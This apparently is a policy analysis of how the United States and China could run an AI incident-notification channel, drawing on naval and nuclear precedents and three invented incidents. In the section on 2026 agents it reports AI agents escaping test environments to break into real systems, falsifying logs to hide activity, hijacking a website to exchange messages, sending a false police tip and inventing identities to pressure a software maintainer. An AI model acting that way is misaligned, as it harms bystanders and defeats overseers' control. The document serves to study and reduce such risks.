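The protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate include standards for AI incidents, such as a common definition and rules on what to report and to whom. The ratings therefore support negotiating a reporting template, but they don't show that a completed notice would be equally safe, because an entry about an unreleased model could be far more sensitive than the blank form. The ratings are also judgments by researchers at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might see the risks differently.

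The same paper describes the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much the others could see. An agreed template would limit detail in a similar way. The United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, so the limits on detail did not protect the treaty from wider disputes.

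### Whether any exchange helps the side that is behind

VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that, the day after the September summit, Trump said he did not want closer cooperation with China on AI because America was far ahead, and that whoever is leading does not want to share. People in Washington who favour a hard line on China can use this to make a broader objection. If American companies have the most capable models, they will probably have more of the incidents worth reporting, and most notices will go from Washington to Beijing. Chinese officials would learn something from each notice about what the best models can do.

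They can also cite American accusations against Chinese companies. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026). On 8 September three agencies named six firms and said the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

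One reply is that a notice like the sample contains less information than companies and newspapers already publish. Anthropic's account of the mistaken visa applications gave the months, the website and the number of forms. Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A Chinese engineer would learn more about American models from the Reuters story than from the entries about Ningbo.

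The sender also benefits from a warning. The freight company has the agent's traces on its own servers, but it does not know that the break-in was an accident, and the United States has good reason to want China to know that. The United States shared technology for a similar reason in the early 1960s, when it was in the lead. It gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

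The talks can leave out the things that would most help China catch up. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

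These replies work well for a single notice about a break-in, but less well for a long series. After twenty notices, analysts in Beijing might be able to tell which companies' unreleased models were improving fastest and how closely each company watched its own. The high threshold that Karson and Koh propose would reduce the number of notices, but it would also keep smaller incidents out of the channel.

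The objection is strongest when someone has stolen a model. Karson and Koh want the channel to cover theft by third parties, and Washington might need China's help to find the thieves. But Beijing would learn from a notice that the thieves had a copy of a leading American model, and Chinese intelligence officers might try to get it. An American official could reasonably withhold the notice until the thieves began using the model in ways that threatened both countries.

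## Whether AI produces encounters like those at sea

The navies could leave most of their secrets out of a complaint because the other side's crew had witnessed the incident. American and Soviet ships met constantly, so their officers always had recent cases to discuss. AI developers, by contrast, work in their own buildings on their own computers. A sceptic can accept that officials could write a notice without exposing secrets and still doubt that they would often have an incident to report.

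### The argument from missing encounters

Pedrozo (2012) says naval incidents fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years of the 1972 agreement taking effect. According to Bogart, Winkler's history lists only some 250 adversarial encounters with the Soviet Union and its clients. The fleets would have passed that total in under three years at Pedrozo's earlier rate, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of an incident.

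Even at forty cases a year, the delegations had more than three new ones a month to review when they met. They still had cases to review half a century later. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes a review of the past year's aircraft interceptions and encounters between ships.

The argument that AI cannot support a similar channel has four premises:

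1. Frequent incidents kept the naval channel in use, so officers knew the procedure and the people on the other side.
2. A collision endangered both crews, so neither navy was doing the other a favour by avoiding one.
3. Each navy could repay the other's conduct. If Soviet ships crowded an American carrier one month, American ships could crowd a Soviet cruiser the next, or return restraint with restraint.
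4. AI developers in the two countries never meet in this way. An accident at an American laboratory harms the laboratory or some bystander, and Chinese engineers may never hear of it.

If all four are true, an AI channel would go unused for long periods and its staff would get out of practice. Neither country could easily reward the other for using it well.

The premise about frequency is weaker than it looks, because a channel seems to need some real business but not a case every week. By Pedrozo's figures, the agreement cut incidents by more than half within two years, yet the reviews continued for decades. The leaders' hotline between Washington and Moscow had no steady supply of minor incidents, but the two governments still used it dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks.

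The premises about shared danger and reciprocity are harder to answer. Each navy had spy ships within the other's reach, but an American AI company is not similarly exposed to a Chinese one unless their systems start encountering each other.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The agent was pursuing the test's objective, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had announced the attack the week before without knowing whose agent was responsible.

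Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own security tests and found that three of its models had reached the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left an internet connection open. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

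Several competing developers made similar disclosures within weeks. In September, OpenAI said its agents had also used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though they read only public information. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* adds that Transluce, a research laboratory, traced a failed attempt to hack an Education Department site to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. Transluce later found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Medicare break-in in Australia is part of the same series of cases.

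The organisations affected were bystanders in the rivalry between the United States and China. None of those named in these reports is Chinese, though one of the three in Anthropic's disclosure could be, since Xinhua does not identify them.

In October, researchers reported a case in China in which a group of agents running on Tencent's cloud had tried to get past the protections on Alibaba's map service, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Thorbecke, in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, says the researchers found no sign that the agents had entered private systems, and Tencent later confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models. This was an encounter between two rival companies' systems, but both companies were Chinese.

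There is no public case of an American or Chinese AI agent accidentally breaking into a system in the other country. On 15 November, Christopher LaRoche was still writing about such an incident as a possibility, in the article quoted by The Straits Times.

People in each country are already studying accidents that began in the other. The News International's *Chinese AI model's role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) reports that a Chinese model helped to identify and stop the OpenAI agent. Most of the people who found the agents on Tencent's cloud had met at a San Francisco hackathon. In September, China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website to exchange messages, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

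An AI intrusion from one country into the other could easily be missing from the public record. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation." A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network might also say nothing, either to study the agent or to hide how it got in.

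Agents also act with little regard for borders. One of Anthropic's models was making up practice tasks for randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. If enough agents do this kind of work, some will probably end up on Chinese systems. The premise that the two sides never meet fits the known cases but is a poor prediction of future ones.

### Drones, networks and laboratories

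Physical encounters between autonomous military systems would resemble the naval case most closely. A drone that strays towards a Chinese ship, as in Ruhl's South China Sea example, is visible to both sides. Such encounters could become frequent, and each military could respond in kind to the other's conduct. The danger is less evenly shared, though, because a drone has no crew.

These events are a reason for the militaries to run the channel, since they could discuss them at their yearly maritime talks. The agreement behind those talks left out the system of signals that the Americans and Soviets used, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Signals would be especially useful for uncrewed craft, which have nobody aboard to hail. The American and Chinese navies could agree on a signal that means a craft has lost contact with its controllers.

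AI agents that enter the other country's networks would partly resemble the naval case. The victim can often see the intrusion in its own logs, as a crew could see a ship crossing its bow, and the agents could come from either country. But unlike a ship's crew, the developer's staff are in no danger. Reciprocating is also awkward, because a government that responded by sending its own agents into American networks would turn an accident into an attack. It could more safely reciprocate prompt warnings. Computer emergency response teams are the natural choice to handle these incidents, since they already ask one another to deal with intruding machines. The companies would supply the logs.

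A failure inside one laboratory has little in common with an encounter at sea. If a model evades its developer's controls but stays on the developer's own computers, no foreign crew sees it and no foreign government can complain. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado nevertheless argue that some of these events should trigger an international alert before anyone has confirmed harm. Their examples include a developer losing control of a model, thieves copying its weights, and a model helping someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They argue that there is little time to intervene in such cases, and that no single organisation can see all the possible consequences.

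Only the developer, or a tester working with it, could start such a warning. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic described the case publicly on 23 October. Laboratory failures are therefore a reason for the testing institutes to run the channel, with companies as their main source of information. The nuclear operators who exchanged fault reports after Chernobyl are a better model for this work than the navies, because the operators learned from accidents that only one of them had seen.

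### Messages that treaties required

When accidents are too rare to keep a channel busy, governments can use it for routine messages. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that exchange messages about weapons and military activity. According to the U.S. State Department, the American centre opened there on 1 April 1988 with a single link to its counterpart in the Soviet Ministry of Defence.

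The idea came largely from a working group started by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. Warner had signed the naval agreement in 1972. The group's 1983 report called for centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, and would also discuss nuclear doctrine and forces. The two governments agreed to something narrower. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the centres mainly pass on notifications that other agreements require.

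In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under two agreements, one banning intermediate-range missiles and the other requiring notice of ballistic missile launches. By its tenth anniversary, it had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, alone produced more than 25,000. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* lists weapons data, announcements of inspections and advance notice of major exercises among the messages.

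The treaties that governments signed already settle which messages are worth sending, so nobody has to decide each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as in essence "preauthorized". Staff also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. When a message arrives in Washington, watch officers translate it and pass it to the agencies that need it. If it is urgent, they telephone military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*.

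The American centre also mixed civilian and military leadership. President Reagan named H. Allen Holmes, an assistant secretary of state, as its first director (Reagan Library, 1988). A staff director from the State Department managed daily work, with a deputy from the Defense Department. Under a presidential directive, also held by the Reagan Library, the deputy was to be a senior military officer with operational experience if possible.

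For decades, a mostly civilian office in Washington has dealt with a military one in Moscow. Having a matching counterpart is one of the five tests of ownership, but it may matter less when both sides send messages in a fixed format. A diplomat and a colonel can exchange a launch notice without doing the same job, though they might struggle to discuss why the launch went wrong.

On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the attacks in New York and Washington. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the move was "not directed at Russia." No treaty required that message, but the centre could send it at once because its staff were already on duty and knew the line worked.

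Before launching a research rocket in 1995, Norway notified the Russian Foreign Ministry, but the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence. Russia's warning system detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. They are probably right, though nobody has publicly explained why the original notice didn't reach the Ministry of Defence. Gottemoeller, a former State Department official responsible for arms control, also has reason to think well of the centres.

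The centres' experience with computer security is less encouraging for AI. The United States and Russia began using the link for cyber notifications in 2013, and the American centre also exchanges them with European countries. According to its director, the American centre handled about 33,000 messages between 2017 and 2022, of which only 26 were about cyber matters. Governments had a line, trained staff and plenty of hacking to discuss, but no treaty required them to report it on a schedule. An AI channel reserved for serious incidents could be used just as rarely.

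### What could fill an AI channel

Test messages would be the easiest routine to set up. An officer in Washington could send a form about an invented incident, clearly marked as a test, and the officer in Beijing could acknowledge it and pass it to whoever would have to act. Both sides could time each step. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a similar measure for the nuclear centres: how quickly staff translate and distribute messages.

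A fuller drill could replay the Hugging Face break-in with a Chinese company as the victim. Officials would have to work out who calls the developer, what they can tell Beijing before they know the cause, and who can state that the government did not order the attack. They would probably find that several agencies had expected someone else to handle these tasks.

There are enough real cases to begin yearly reviews. Lawfare notes that the public AI Incident Database has thousands of entries. Gomez and Machado also propose alerts about near misses that reveal a weakness other developers may share, which would give reviewers more to discuss in a year without a disaster. Experts told VOA that even a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments meant to keep the channel open.

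IAPS recommends a standing dialogue with routine exchanges about risks, incidents and each country's rules. It finds that the two governments can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The maritime talks meet those conditions fairly well, although China has broken them off before.

The nuclear centres' record suggests going further and requiring each side to send messages even when nothing has happened. For example, each government could send the other a monthly count of the AI incidents its companies had reported, even if the count was zero. It could also report any change to its reporting rules or duty contacts. These messages would reveal very little, but someone would have to collect the figures from companies every month, and that person would know whom to call in an emergency.

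China has some experience with this kind of exchange. Russia uses its centre to notify China under the 1996 and 1997 agreements on border forces, and the two countries also tell each other about ballistic missile launches. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as not used to routine messages that senior officials do not constantly oversee, and they expect it to need persuading.

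### Practice and ritual

A sceptic could reply that practice becomes ritual when nothing real is at stake. The Defense Telephone Link partly supports this view, since years of test calls taught its Chinese staff to answer the phone but did not give them permission to discuss anything sensitive. Naval officers took their rules seriously because a mistake could drown their own sailors, a motive that drills cannot supply.

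The nuclear centres have themselves come close to being a formality. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, its staff kept exchanging test messages with Washington, so the line still worked, but it carried little that either side needed to know. The daily updates about Russian nuclear forces had stopped, and American officials expected Russia to send less than 10 percent as many notifications that year as in 2019, according to TIME.

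Still, both governments kept using the line to announce missile launches through the worst period in their relations in decades. An office with staff and equipment can take on more work when relations improve, whereas the Geneva AI talks left nothing to restart. The September 2001 message was also possible only because people had kept the line running on thousands of days when nothing happened.

The main problem with the Defense Telephone Link was getting permission to respond, and a better drill could reveal that in advance. A test that ends when the duty officer picks up shows only that the line works. A drill that required an official to approve a reply within an hour would also show whether anyone in Beijing or Washington has the authority to do so. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and that habit would have to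 include the people who approve the replies.

Regular exchanges make it easier to notice when a government withholds information. If a monthly count has arrived on time for two years and then fails to appear, officials on the other side have a reason to ask why. But a government can still withhold what it chooses to, as Russia did in 2023.

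## Dividing the work, tested on three incidents

AI companies hold the records of an incident but cannot speak for a government, and the political officials who can are unable to interpret the records. Several specialists therefore think that no single body can run the channel alone and that the two governments should divide the work.

The Asia Society bases its case for this on how governments are organised. It lists five functions in governing frontier models: testing them, reviewing risks to national security, weighing the effects on industry, coordinating diplomacy and obtaining political approval. No agency in either country performs all five, yet a single incident can involve them all. If an AI agent gets into a power company's network, officials have to treat it as a hacking case, a question about how a model behaves and possibly an act of war. The Asia Society therefore expects a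 "layered and flexible architecture", in which expert bodies handle technical questions while security and diplomatic institutions oversee them.

### State and CAISI, facing the Foreign Ministry and the CAC

Karson and Koh of IAPS published an early detailed plan for dividing the work. Their channel would link only the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI and each extra party would bring its own agenda. It would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. It would carry technical facts about urgent incidents, not slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

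The State Department would lead on the American side. Its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is likely to deal with models that have advanced hacking abilities, and the department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would supply the technical knowledge. It is the developers' main contact in government, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to set standards for responding to AI incidents.

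On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. The obvious person for the ministry to name is Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms control department, coordinates its work on AI, and has co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Karson and Koh also consider having the CAC lead, to connect the channel more directly to technical experts. They hope the CAC could pass a notice to those experts without first sending it up the political chain, though nobody has yet tested this with an American warning.

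Three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. Karson and Koh borrow the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, but they prefer "notification" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. If the tiers followed that distinction, staff would exchange routine information between incidents, send a notice when an incident began, and consult while engineers contained it. CAISI could do most of the routine work, but the State Department would have to be involved in any notice sent on the government's behalf.

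Karson and Koh also respond to the fear that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part. They think neither government would use the channel as leverage if both felt roughly equally at risk. As a sign of this, they note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that Beijing takes such incidents seriously, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese officials would expect to gain as much from the channel as American ones.

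### A dialogue with subgroups

IAPS later proposed a larger arrangement, a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, much as the two presidents' representatives led the Strategic and Economic Dialogue between 2009 and 2016. Subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and cybersecurity staff from civilian and military bodies. The two governments would introduce the dialogue in phases.

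Including industry would address a common complaint about the official talks. The Straits Times gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the alert system would work. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, says governments need a way to use the knowledge of companies and scientists while still making the decisions themselves. A subgroup could do this if company engineers explained the facts and officials decided what to send.

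The two sides would adapt existing defence channels to handle physical accidents involving military AI. One such channel is the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. At the December 2025 round, Alvaro Smith, an American civilian official responsible for China policy, met Major General Ye Jiang of the Central Military Commission's office for international cooperation, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. Officials in such posts would have to ask a fleet why a particular drone had changed course.

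IAPS bases the format of its dialogue on the US and Chinese militaries' yearly maritime talks. Their working group did not meet between late 2021 and April 2024, according to AFP's *US, China resume talks on safe military interactions* (2024). The talks still gave the two militaries a familiar format to return to.

### Who should be in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, care more about who attends the talks than which agency hosts them. In their account, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. When they wrote in July 2026, China was rumoured to be considering sending Cai Qi, one of its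 most powerful officials. They argued that if it did, the United States should send people of suitable rank along with the experts.

Others dispute that account. The Asia Society considers the American officials generalists, and Geopolitechs lists technical ministries on the Chinese side. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as technical. Chhabra ran technology policy at the White House, which is different from testing models. If that is the disagreement, then besides experts, the delegations need people who have examined a misbehaving model and are allowed to speak.

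MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange of good practice in which neither side gives anything up. They think it is too soon for the crisis mechanism with agreed "red lines" that Paul Triolo has suggested, but they would consider a promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. Their plan would help officials understand one another's warnings, but it does not specify who would be on duty to send them.

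Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* puts politicians more firmly in charge. Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead quarterly meetings, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would operate continuously between them. The White House science office would coordinate much of the technical work. The plan would add a permanent staff to the present arrangement but leave it with the trade negotiators. Bill, who says he wrote the proposal with the AI model Astra, is sceptical that it can happen.

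Moving the channel to the State Department might not separate it from those disputes either. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat on either side of Trump. Both men's departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### The place of the militaries

The designs differ most on the role of the armed forces. Karson and Koh would leave them out, while the later IAPS dialogue gives them a role. Ruhl proposes either a hotline for both civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over the existing lines. He takes the second idea from a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents. Washington and Beijing have so far kept military crisis communications separate from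 the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Governments can divide this work by type of incident or by task. If they divide it by type, the navies handle a drone accident from beginning to end, and someone else handles an escaped commercial model. This minimizes handovers, but officials first have to decide what type of incident it is. If they divide it by task, one body establishes the facts, another approves the message and a third sends it. Nobody has to classify the incident, but every message passes through several offices.

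The types would also have to match the agencies' expertise. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests organising the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Under that scheme, a runaway drone and a runaway chatbot would both count as malfunctions, although no agency in either country is expert in both.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The three incidents below are invented and less extreme than that. In each, single ownership means the present arrangement, in which Bessent's office deals with He Lifeng's. Divided ownership means Karson and Koh's first design in the first two incidents. In the third, it means using the defence channels, as the later IAPS design would.

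### Invented incident 1: an agent in a hospital

At nine on a Friday evening in Washington, an American company is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills, and someone has left an internet connection open. The agent mistakes a hospital in Changsha for part of the exercise and breaks into the system that holds patients' test results. It is Saturday morning in Changsha, and doctors at the hospital cannot open the results.

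| Step | Treasury, facing He Lifeng's office | State and CAISI, facing the Foreign Ministry and CAC | Where delay arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Hospital staff, and later the company | The same | In the company's monitoring, under either arrangement |
| Who confirms the facts | The company, with CAISI explaining its logs to Treasury | The company and CAISI | At Treasury, which has to find and brief the experts |
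| Who may disclose them | Bessent, after asking the president if necessary | State, after consulting the White House | At State, unless it has standing permission |
| Who answers | He's office, after consulting the CAC | The Foreign Ministry, with the CAC | At He's office, which does not run the CAC |
| Who stops the harm | The company and the hospital | The same | Nowhere, if neither waits for permission |

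Hospital staff would probably call the police before anyone thought of using the channel. China's Ministry of Public Security, which polices companies' network security, would see an intrusion coming from American addresses and might open an investigation before the CAC heard about it. Beijing would then be the one asking whether the United States had done this on purpose.

State and CAISI could give a better answer together than either could alone. CAISI could explain the company's logs, which would show a test that had gone wrong, and State could pass on a White House assurance that no agency had ordered the intrusion. The assurance would not be very credible without the logs. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies, and that the promise failed partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent.

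Bessent could obtain the assurance sooner because he is closer to the president. But his counterpart, He Lifeng, is responsible for finance, commerce and the trade talks, not for the CAC. A message to He Lifeng would therefore reach a very senior official outside the CAC's chain of command, whose staff would have to ask another leader's organisation for help.

The two agencies might also disagree about whether to send a notice. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed notices for incidents that could threaten national security, and Karson and Koh also set a high threshold. An incident at one hospital might not meet either threshold. CAISI's staff might want to warn China because the agent had escaped its test, while State's might see a local computer failure that was already over. Treasury could decide alone, but it would know less about what the agent might do next.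 The simplest remedy would be to let either agency start a notice without the other's consent.

### Invented incident 2: criminals with an open-weight model

A criminal group downloads a model that a Chinese company has published for anyone to run. The group removes the safeguards, rents servers in four countries and uses the model to attack a water company in Ohio and a gas distributor in Shandong. The group demands a ransom from both companies.

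The victims notice the attacks separately. The water company tells CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The gas distributor tells the police and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response team. Neither country knows about the other's case. They would find out fastest if CISA and CNCERT/CC compared technical traces, such as the addresses of the rented servers.

Under the present arrangement, each team would have to send its findings up to a trade negotiator's office and wait for the other team's to come back down. Karson and Koh's design would be a little faster because CNCERT/CC works closely with the CAC, but it would still route CISA's findings through State. The later IAPS design, which has a cybersecurity subgroup, would suit this incident best if the subgroup's members could contact one another directly between meetings.

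Identifying the model the criminals had used would be harder. The developer would have no logs from the group's servers. CAISI has tested Chinese models and might recognise this one, but an American laboratory that named a Chinese product during a crisis would seem to be accusing its maker. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. American officials could avoid this argument at first by sending only the server addresses, which the Chinese team needs more urgently than the model's name.

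They would also have to decide whether the incident belonged in the channel. Karson and Koh include misuse by criminals but send clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. On the first day, American investigators might see a Chinese model attacking an American water company and suspect the Chinese government, and some could argue for keeping quiet until they knew more. A single owner would face the same doubt, but divided ownership would add a dispute over which office should handle the case, which might cause Chinese investigators to lose a day. The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing to handle any attack of unknown origin through the channel until there is evidence of a state's involvement.

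The CAC could not stop the attacks by itself. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in the Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules apply to companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China. The CAC could press the developer to withdraw the download and warn its users, but the criminals would keep their copies. Under the newest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance and would come too late to help here.

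The companies that rent out the servers could switch them off, and police could arrest the group. Karson and Koh's pairing of agencies includes neither the companies nor the police. Treasury does better at this step because it can trace and block ransom payments. Any design for an AI channel would still need police cooperation.

### Invented incident 3: a drone near a destroyer

An American uncrewed boat patrolling the South China Sea at night loses contact with its operators. It is six nautical miles from a Chinese destroyer that is barely moving, and it is heading straight for the ship at 20 knots, which gives it 18 minutes until it arrives.

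The operators notice within a minute or two that the link has failed. The destroyer's crew see a small, fast craft on their radar. The operators know the boat's last instructions and whether it is armed, and they can tell the nearest American warship, which can radio the destroyer. The Chinese captain then has to decide whether to believe the call, and whether to move out of the way or fire.

Eighteen minutes would be too short for Treasury to send a useful warning, and probably too short for State or the Defense Telephone Link. Only officers near the scene could send one in time, and they would need permission in advance. A navy that ran the whole exchange would therefore do better than any combination of agencies in the capitals.

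Better equipment could help even more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft, including a way to show that nobody is controlling them. It says the United States could benefit from adopting such measures even without China's agreement. In this incident, the boat could flash a distinctive light and send a radio message as soon as it lost its link. The Americans would need to publish the signal's meaning beforehand so that the Chinese captain could understand it. A boat designed to stop its engine when it lost contact would be safer still.

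Different people would need to talk the next day. Suppose the destroyer has sunk the boat. Chinese officials want to know why it was there, and American officials want the wreckage back. Naval officers can exchange times and positions, but only political leaders can settle an argument about American patrols near China.

Then investigators discover that the boat's steering software was built on a commercial AI model that also guides cargo ships, so the incident now involves civilian shipping too. The navy could tell its Chinese counterpart about the accident but might have no authority to discuss the company's model, and State might assume that the navy had already discussed it. The IAPS designs would need a rule for this case, such as keeping the navy responsible for the boat while the civilian channel issues a separate warning about cargo ships.

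### What division costs

In the hospital incident, the first notice would take six handovers by a rough count, whether the channel had divided owners or kept its present ones. With divided owners, the notice would go from the company to CAISI, State, the Foreign Ministry, the CAC, CNCERT/CC and finally the hospital. With the present owners, Treasury and He's office would replace State and the Foreign Ministry. If each handover took half an hour, the hospital would wait three hours either way.

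Dividing the work therefore adds less delay than it seems to, because a single political owner would still have to consult most of the same people. But division would have other drawbacks.

Rivalry between agencies is one problem. The Asia Society expects the National Security Agency to insist on a major role in assessing frontier models, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not State. A State official who wanted a CAISI tester at three in the morning could ask for one but not order it. In China, where several ministries have a claim on AI, an official could pass a difficult notice to another ministry and later say it was not his responsibility.

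Dividing the work would also cause a problem when one government wanted to punish the other. Unlike the Soviet navy, an agency with a sixth of the work would gain little credit from the channel and lose little if it closed. The State Department has many other dealings with China to protect, and its leaders might give up an AI desk to save a presidential visit.

Supporters of dividing the work can reply that a channel with several owners is harder to shut down all at once. If Beijing withdrew its officers from one subgroup, the testers and emergency teams could keep meeting. The events of 2022 offer little support for this, since China suspended talks run by several agencies at once. Separate owners would protect the channel only if Beijing wanted to keep part of it open. A strong single owner doesn't guarantee that talks will continue either, as the long break in the maritime talks showed.

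### One desk and a named director

Karson and Koh suggest that each government set up an AI risk reduction centre, like the nuclear ones, where agencies can divide the work within one office. The American centre would have a director from the State Department, a deputy from CAISI, and staff from both. Companies and the Chinese government would then have just one office to contact.

In the hospital incident, the notice would go from the company to the American desk, then to the Chinese desk, then to CNCERT/CC, and then to the hospital. At half an hour per handover, four handovers instead of six would take two hours instead of three. Familiarity would probably help more, because a diplomat and a model tester who had drilled together would know what each needed from the other.

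A desk would also give its director a reason to defend the channel, because closing it would end the director's only job. Karson and Koh want formal recognition, lasting funding and provisions for renewal, which the director could cite when a minister proposed suspending contact. The director would still be a middle-ranking official arguing with a cabinet member, and in 1985 American admirals lost a similar argument over the navies' annual review.

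The Asia Society would like a more powerful figure, a new White House AI adviser who could draw on every agency. The adviser could get answers faster than a director at State. But White House advisers leave when the president does, and often sooner, so the adviser would be more useful protecting the desk than running it.

The desk would need written permission to send certain notices without asking first. If every message still required the president's approval, putting State and CAISI staff in the same room would save only a few minutes. The permission could cover when an incident happened, which systems it affected and whether the company had contained it. The White House would keep control of any statement about what the government had done.

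CAISI's part would be the weakest on the American side for now, because it has no permanent head to choose a deputy or decide how many testers it can spare. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could name Sun Xiaobo as director immediately, but he could not order the CAC to send him staff.
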